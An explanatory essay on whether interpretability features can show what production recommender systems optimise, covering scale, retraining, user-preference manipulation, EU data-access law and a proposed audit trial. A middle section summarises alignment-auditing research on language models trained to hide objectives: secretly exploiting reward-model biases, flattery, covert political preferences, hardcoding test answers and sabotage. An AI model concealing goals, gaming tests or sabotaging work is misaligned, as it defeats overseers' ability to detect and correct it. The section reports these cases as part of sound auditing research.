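The one published test of a sparse autoencoder in a recommender with live traffic used it for compression. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Recombee, which provides recommendations for other businesses. The client was a media company with around 100 million items, and each version of the system served about 8.5 million users. The autoencoder reduced the item embeddings from 307 to 26 gigabytes, and the click-through rate fell by 1.35%. The embeddings came from a model that reads text, and the researchers did not label any latents. There seems to be no published study in which researchers named features inside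 a recommender serving live traffic and tested what those features did.

### The distance to production scale

| Study | Items | Numbers per embedding | Latents | Did researchers label the latents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arviv and colleagues, films | about 3,700 | 20 | 22 | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,125 to 27,065 | 64 | 1,024 | yes |
| Spišák and colleagues, films | 40,857 | 1,024 | 8,192 | yes |
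| Alfasi and colleagues | 182,207 | 20 | 50 | yes |
| Kasalický and colleagues | about 100 million | 768 | 4,096 | no |

The catalogue at Recombee's client is about 550 times larger than the largest one with labelled latents. The networks differ even more in size. A transformer with three layers of width 64 has about 150,000 weights outside its embeddings, while Kuaishou's OneRec-Think has 8 billion parameters.

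A larger embedding table mainly requires more computation, and the amount is modest. A dictionary's size depends on the length of the embeddings and the number of latents, not on how many items or users there are. Kasalický and colleagues trained a dictionary in about 100 seconds on one graphics processor, using about 50 million embeddings. Applying a dictionary of 4,096 latents to 500 million embeddings of 256 numbers each would take about three times as many multiplications as the encoding in that run. Storing and moving the embeddings would probably be harder than decomposing them.

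Reading the ranking model would take more work, because it uses much more than embeddings. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026) describes a production ranker whose inputs include counts of past behaviour, categories and the predictions of other models. A latent in such a network might track another model's prediction, and researchers would have to examine that model to find out what the prediction depends on. This too is feasible with enough effort, as long as they have access to every model involved.

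### Retraining and old dictionaries

Companies retrain recommenders often, and a dictionary describes only the version it was built from. Rotating the embeddings changes their numbers but not the predictions. For example, rotating both embeddings from the start of this section by 90 degrees would change the user's from (1, 2) to (−2, 1) and the film's from (3, 0.5) to (−0.5, 3). The score would still be 4, but the old dictionary would give the film −0.5 parts horror and 3 parts popular.

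A model retrained from new random weights could easily have such a difference. If training instead continues from the previous day's weights, the directions may move only a little, but nobody seems to have published measurements of this for a live recommender. Kozaczuk and colleagues studied fixed snapshots and left changes over time to later work.

Training a new dictionary each day would be feasible at the speeds above. Keeping the labels up to date is harder, because dictionaries trained from different random weights differ even when the model stays the same. One solution would be to move each label to the new latent that responds to the same items. That should work for films, which stay in the catalogue for years. X drops posts from the feed after 48 hours, so it would have to keep a fixed set of old posts and run them through each new version. This would take time and money, but retraining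 doesn't make it impossible in principle to read a recommender's features.

### Items known only by number

When a recommender represents items only as identifiers, researchers have to match those identifiers to titles, tags or descriptions from outside the model before they can name its latents. Companies usually have this information, and language models can describe images, videos and posts that lack it, so the main obstacle to getting the missing text is cost.

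A more basic difficulty is that metadata covers what people record about items, while the model learns from what users do. Kozaczuk and colleagues expect latents to get uncertain labels when the titles and categories given to the labelling model don't capture their pattern. Some of their MovieLens latents tracked how active users were rather than what they liked, and the researchers had to relabel these separately. A latent for videos that people watch in bed might look like a random mixture to anyone with only the titles. Adding the time of day and device type would help here, but someone would have to think of including them.

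Missing metadata also distorts the scores. Arviv and colleagues' crime latent responded to films that fitted the theme but lacked the "crime" tag, and these responses counted as errors. Better tags would fix this, but they would not help with the patterns discussed earlier that have no name yet. Those patterns limit, in principle, any method that explains a model in existing words.

In some recommendation models, including X's, hashing can put unrelated posts in the same row of the embedding table. Researchers who have the formula for computing each post's combined embedding could examine those embeddings instead of single rows.

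### Who can look

Outsiders cannot apply any of these methods to a production recommender without its weights, its embeddings and enough user histories to interpret them. X's demonstration model lets outsiders practise the methods, but it doesn't include real users' records. The obstacle is access, not cost or a limit of the methods. A company could give researchers access voluntarily, or a law could require it to.

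Privacy is a reason for caution. The experiment that found new parents and people who had moved house used embeddings made only from purchases. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that readable embeddings make such sensitive facts easier to infer for anyone who has the embeddings and the example histories needed to label them. They also point out that once latents have names, a company can find the sensitive ones and exclude them or switch them off.

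## Whether features can show what a recommender optimises

Outsiders now lack access to a platform's weights, its embeddings and enough user histories to interpret them. If a platform gave researchers all of these, they could find features for genre, popularity and much else, and change them to see how the recommendations respond. Whether they would also learn what the system optimises depends partly on what they mean by "optimises".

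### Four meanings of "optimise"

| Meaning | In a recommender like X's | Is it inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | the error in predicting likes, replies and other actions | no, though it shaped the weights |
| Serving formula | the weighted sum that turns the predictions into a score | no |
| Cues | whatever the network relies on to make its predictions | yes |
| Effect over time | how users' habits, tastes and opinions change as they use the feed | no |

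Engineers can read the training objective in the training code, but nobody can reliably infer it from the weights. On a platform where people click on nearly everything they like and nothing else, a network trained to predict clicks would end up much the same as one trained to predict likes.

X keeps its serving formula in a separate file, but training a generative recommender such as Kuaishou's OneRec puts part of the trade-off between likes and replies into the model's weights.

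Feature research directly studies the cues a network uses. A recommender's effect over time depends on the network, the ranking formula, the users, the people who write posts and every later round of training. A feed could therefore make its users angrier even if nobody had included anger in an objective or a formula.

### From features to goals

The hopeful argument for reading a recommender's goal from its features has four premises:

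1. The features that researchers find are the ones the network uses.
2. Researchers can measure how much each feature changes the score.
3. The score expresses the system's goal.
4. An account based on these features predicts what the system would do if conditions changed.

Steering experiments on small recommenders support the first premise for individual features such as popularity. But many of a network's features play no part in a given decision, and it is harder to identify the ones that do. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* on models whose decision rules they knew. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to select a film, from ten labelled facts such as its release year. Each copy followed a random rule that used one to four of the facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability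 tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

The table gives the results for models that were not trained to explain themselves, which are the closest to a recommender. The last column combines precision and recall for naming the facts in the rule.

| Help given to the agent | Decisions predicted correctly | Facts named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% | 63.2% |
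| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 60.2% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method. Both helped because they picked out the facts that affected the decision. Scores based on latents did no better than chance at separating the facts in the rule from the rest. The dictionaries were trained on the original Gemma model, so ones trained on the altered copies might have done better. Still, these rules were far simpler than anything a production ranker learns.

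The advantage of looking inside the model also shrank as the agents saw more decisions. Relevance patching added about 10 percentage points when the agents had only three decisions to learn from. A company can query its own recommender millions of times, so it may gain little from internal tools when it only wants to predict ordinary recommendations.

The second premise is sounder. When the score is a dot product, each latent's contribution is exact, and in a deeper network researchers can change a feature and run the network again. But they also have to carry the result through the serving formula. Suppose that strengthening an outrage feature raises the chance of a click by 0.02, of a reply by 0.01 and of a report by 0.0002. With the weights that X published in August 2026, the score changes by:

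0.4 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0002 = 0.011

If X lowered the weight on replies from 5 to 3, the change in a post's score would be −0.009. The same feature in the same network would then push posts down the feed, so nobody can measure its effect on the ranking without the weighting formula.

The third premise is the weakest, because the score reflects only what engineers wrote into the formula. The company may use the formula as a stand-in for revenue or time in the app, and the formula may be a poor guide to what users want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered audit of Twitter, compared the engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political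 tweets it selected, so a high score there was evidence of expected engagement but not of satisfaction.

The fourth premise covers both new inputs to the same network and changes to the system itself. New inputs are the easier case, but even there Zhong and colleagues found gains of only 3–5 points. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and engagement was still higher after the campaign ended. Studying the network's features before the campaign could not have revealed this result, because it came from data that did not yet exist.

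### A feature for outrage

Suppose a network that predicts clicks contains a feature for outrage. Researchers have confirmed that the feature is high for angry posts. They have also confirmed that the network uses it, because switching it off lowers the predicted chance of a click on such a post from 6% to 5%. At least three explanations fit these results.

Outrage may only predict clicks. People click on 6% of angry posts and 5% of similar calm ones, and the network has learned this just as it might learn that people click on football posts on match days.

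Alternatively, the company may reward outrage. Suppose people click on 5% of posts, angry or not, but engineers make each click on an angry post count 1.2 times in training because arguments keep people on the site. The network's best prediction for an angry post is then 1.2 × 0.05 / (1.2 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 6%. The company could instead apply the extra weight in the serving formula, which would leave the network the same as under the first explanation.

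Or a recommender may get more clicks by making users angrier. Suppose people click on 5% of angry posts when the platform first shows them, and on 6% after months of seeing them. The company keeps choosing the versions of its recommender that get the most clicks, but the network itself has learned only the current click rate.

The feature is the same in all three cases, and so is the result of switching it off. Other tests separate them:

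| Explanation | Test | Result if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage merely predicts clicks | show some posts at random and compare predicted clicks with real ones | predictions match, and the code contains no bonus |
| The company rewards outrage | make the same comparison, and read the training code and the formula | predictions are too high for angry posts, or the formula adds a bonus |
| The system profits from making users angrier | give a random group of users fewer angry posts for several months | their interest in angry posts falls below that of other users, and the platform loses clicks |

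More than one explanation can be true. The random posts matter because the posts a recommender selects are not a fair sample. The feature would still be useful, since its discovery might be why anyone ran these tests, and researchers could use it to measure outrage across millions of posts.

Even the last test could show that users become angrier and that the platform gains from this, but not whether any part of the system selects recommendations because they have that effect.

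### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A hypothetical user sees 100 posts a month and clicks on 5 if they are calm or 4 if they are angry. A month of angry posts changes the user's tastes, so the next 100 angry posts get 8 clicks. Over two months, calm posts get 10 clicks and angry posts get 12. A system that maximises this month's clicks will show calm posts, while one that maximises clicks over both months will show angry ones. Both systems can use the same click predictor, and its predictions can be accurate throughout.

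Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will take such a gain. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training procedure would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to show angry posts is present in both systems, but choosing by this month's clicks does not reveal it.

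The simplest of their experiments had two random quantities to predict, both with an average of zero, so the best immediate prediction for each was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost always settled on the intended answer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up immediate accuracy to make later predictions easier, even though the measure of error had not changed.

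A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked their recommendations came less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. When recommenders trained with and without it were compared at the same accuracy, it caused more drift only where accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders could not exploit the incentive. Moving learners between environments, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier influence, worked as a remedy in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

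The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that the training objective alone doesn't determine whether a system exploits changes in its users. It isn't evidence of how much real users change, because the researchers built the drift into it. Companies that repeatedly test versions on live users and keep the most successful ones run a selection process like the simulated one, but slower and with far fewer versions.

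Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how a recommender shifts its users' preferences. They represented a user's preferences u and an item x as vectors, and defined the item's value to the user as the dot product u · x. They could then value the same recommendations by three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with a random recommender. The last set is a rough estimate of how preferences would change without the recommender's influence.

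| Simulated recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' starting preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The immediate recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty consisted of the same two measures as the last two columns, so the good results there are partly due to this design. The researchers also chose simulated users whom a recommender could manipulate to increase engagement.

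Carroll and colleagues then used 7,500 simulated user histories, each covering ten interactions with earlier recommenders, to train a model of how users change. The model's estimates ranked the long-term recommenders correctly, although individual values were sometimes far off. A company could in principle do the same with its own records before releasing a new version of its recommender, but it would have to make assumptions about how preferences lead to choices.

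It is also unclear which changes in taste count as bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of how a system should treat people whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences, in one step and in total, compared with a baseline system. Someone still has to choose that baseline, which cannot be read from the network's features.

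*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments with human participants, in which rankings updated as people used them. Rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement produced more polarised audiences than neutral rankings did.

Training for long-term outcomes might leave a trace in the weights. If a feature raised a post's score by more than any immediate response could explain, researchers would have a reason to suspect such training. None of the studies above looked for such a trace. If the selection for long-term outcomes happens in live tests of whole systems, the click predictor may contain no trace of it.

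### The audit of a hidden objective

The closest anyone has come to reading an objective from inside a network was in a language model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four human teams to find an objective that a model had been trained to hide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

This was the original version of the test that researchers later used for natural language autoencoders. Auditors studied a model that secretly exploited the biases of reward models. The model had learned of 52 such biases from invented documents, and the auditors had to work out that its dozens of odd habits all served the single aim of pleasing the reward model.

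Some methods that use only a model's text gave clues about the biases. When researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about them, compared with 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person.

Sparse autoencoders also helped, but largely indirectly. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to training documents that described the biases openly. Its results with AI agents on the same task fitted this account. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. In the later test, agents that had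 the older tools but not the training data rarely succeeded.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the experiment on an open model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in much the same way and searched a public dictionary trained without the invented documents. Both text-based methods failed this time, but the dictionary search succeeded in finding a latent linked to the biases. It was among the 20 latents with the highest total activation at the start of the model's replies, and it was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the biases.

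The latent does link behaviours that seem unrelated, but in the model before this training it was mostly active on chemistry and other technical text, so a standard label would not have mentioned reward models. The researchers also knew the objective before they looked. They did not run a blind audit, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped in one.

*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 52% to 58% with the three best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped most with a model that had a hidden dislike of AI regulation. The investigator identified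 that dislike in 1 of 16 attempts without a sparse autoencoder, 8 with one, and 14 with an activation oracle.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe cases where a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The dictionary revealed latents for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and did not work out the behaviour.

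### What carries over to recommenders

The most successful auditing tools depend on the model producing text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often models mentioned a hidden bias in their written reasoning and how often auditors found it from the text alone. Most recommenders don't produce text, so auditors couldn't use these tools on them, but they could run a recommender on any combination of user and item and get an exact number.

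The lesson about training data applies more directly to recommenders. People inside a platform can read the training code to learn the recommender's objective, and should do so before training a dictionary. Features become more important when the code isn't enough to determine the objective, for instance when the reward is itself a trained network or the data has introduced a bias.

All of these audits used planted objectives. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training implants such behaviours, that results vary with the training method, and that success may not transfer to behaviour that arises naturally. A production recommender's behaviour comes from billions of interactions and may be spread more thinly through the network than planted behaviour.

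### Evidence from outside the network

A published formula is direct evidence of how much weight a company gives each predicted action. If the company uses that formula, studying features cannot provide better evidence of those weights.

Audits with test accounts cover more of the system. Researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as how often they click on angry posts, and compare the feeds. The feeds reflect retrieval, ranking, the formula and the safety rules, and the researchers need no access to any of them. They learn what the whole system responds to but not which part is responsible. Scripted accounts also have no opinions to change, so they cannot reveal effects on users.

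Field experiments can measure how changing a feed's ranking affects its users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X on people's computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives moved up posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

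Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's feed had already maximised the time these people spent on the site, no reordering should have increased it. X's formula may have favoured other actions, or its predictions may have been imperfect. The extension could not change mobile apps, so total time on X may not have risen.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Stray and colleagues report that several large studies on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored the chronological feed, found no effect on polarisation. A ten-day experiment that moved polarising posts down the feed on X reduced polarisation by 2.1 degrees.

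*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned active US users of X to either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for seven weeks. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right?* puts the number of users at nearly 5,000. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged. According to figures quoted from the paper, they also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* reports that switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no effect on political attitudes. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow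 conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

This is good evidence of an effect over time, but it doesn't show that X intended it. As with outrage, the network may have learned that conservative posts got more clicks, the company may have favoured them, or the feed may have created its own audience for them. A study of features could help with the first explanation by showing whether the network responded to political leaning itself or to something that often accompanies it. X has replaced its ranking model since 2023, so the result may not apply to the current feed.

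### What European law opens up

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some people more information than others. Everyone is entitled to a general description, because Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. A platform could list "how likely you are to click", and that would be true under all three explanations of the outrage feature.

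Authorities can ask for much more from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, authorities can request data to check whether a platform obeys the law, and can require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The European Commission can also order access to a platform's algorithms during an inspection. A regulator with the right staff could therefore probably get access to a model's internals.

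Researchers can request data from platforms in two ways, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Those who meet certain criteria can apply to a platform for data that is already public. Vetted researchers can request other data to study systemic risks in the EU, including harm to mental health and to minors. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) says the rules cover platforms' internal data, and Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) says requests can concern how recommendations and algorithms operate.

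It is unclear whether researchers could use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to obtain weights and activations. They would have to show that they need them to study a systemic risk, and a platform can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Requests for records of what users saw, or for results of a company's own experiments, are much easier to justify, but even those data may be slow to arrive. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to using Article 40.

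### What a credible trial would need

A trial on a production recommender would have to start with versions whose goals somebody knows, since otherwise nobody could mark the answers. It would need the current ranking model, the code and data to retrain it, the serving formula, and user histories that stay on the company's computers. A harmless topic such as gardening could take the place of outrage. The trial could then run as follows:

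1. Engineers train twelve versions of the ranking model. In four, gardening merely predicts clicks. In four, clicks on gardening posts count extra. The last four learn from simulated users who grow fonder of gardening the more they see of it, with a reward for long-term clicks.
2. The engineers adjust the versions so that gardening posts get similar scores in all twelve. Otherwise the size of the effect could give the answer away.
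3. One team of auditors gets the weights, the activations and a sample of histories. Another gets the same histories and can query the versions but not look inside. Neither sees the training code.
4. Both teams classify every version. They also predict in writing how the share of gardening posts would change if the engineers switched off the gardening feature, changed the formula or retrained the model without the bonus.
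5. The engineers make those changes and compare the results with the predictions.
6. Both teams repeat the predictions for the unaltered production model, and the company tests them over several months on a small random group of users who have agreed to take part.

The team without internal access is the most important control. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can help only if its output contains information that the auditors' other evidence lacks:

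gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is that extra information about a yes-or-no decision, measured in nats. Complete uncertainty about such a decision is 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Without the comparison team, a high score might reflect only what anyone could have learned by querying the model.

Other controls guard against false alarms. The four versions with no planted goal would show how often auditors report one anyway. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent, in which a person working with an AI agent identified three sabotaging models and did not flag two harmless ones. The auditors should also compare the gardening feature with random directions of the same length, and their dictionary with the partly random ones described earlier.

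The organisers would have to say in advance what counts as failure. Classifying fewer than eight of the twelve versions correctly would be a reasonable threshold, because someone guessing among the three kinds would get at least eight right about 2% of the time. The trial would also fail if the team with internal access did no better than the other team, or if its predictions about the production model were no more accurate than the other team's. In either case, the auditors might have found features that reliably represent gardening, but these would have added nothing to what they could learn from outside about what the system optimises.
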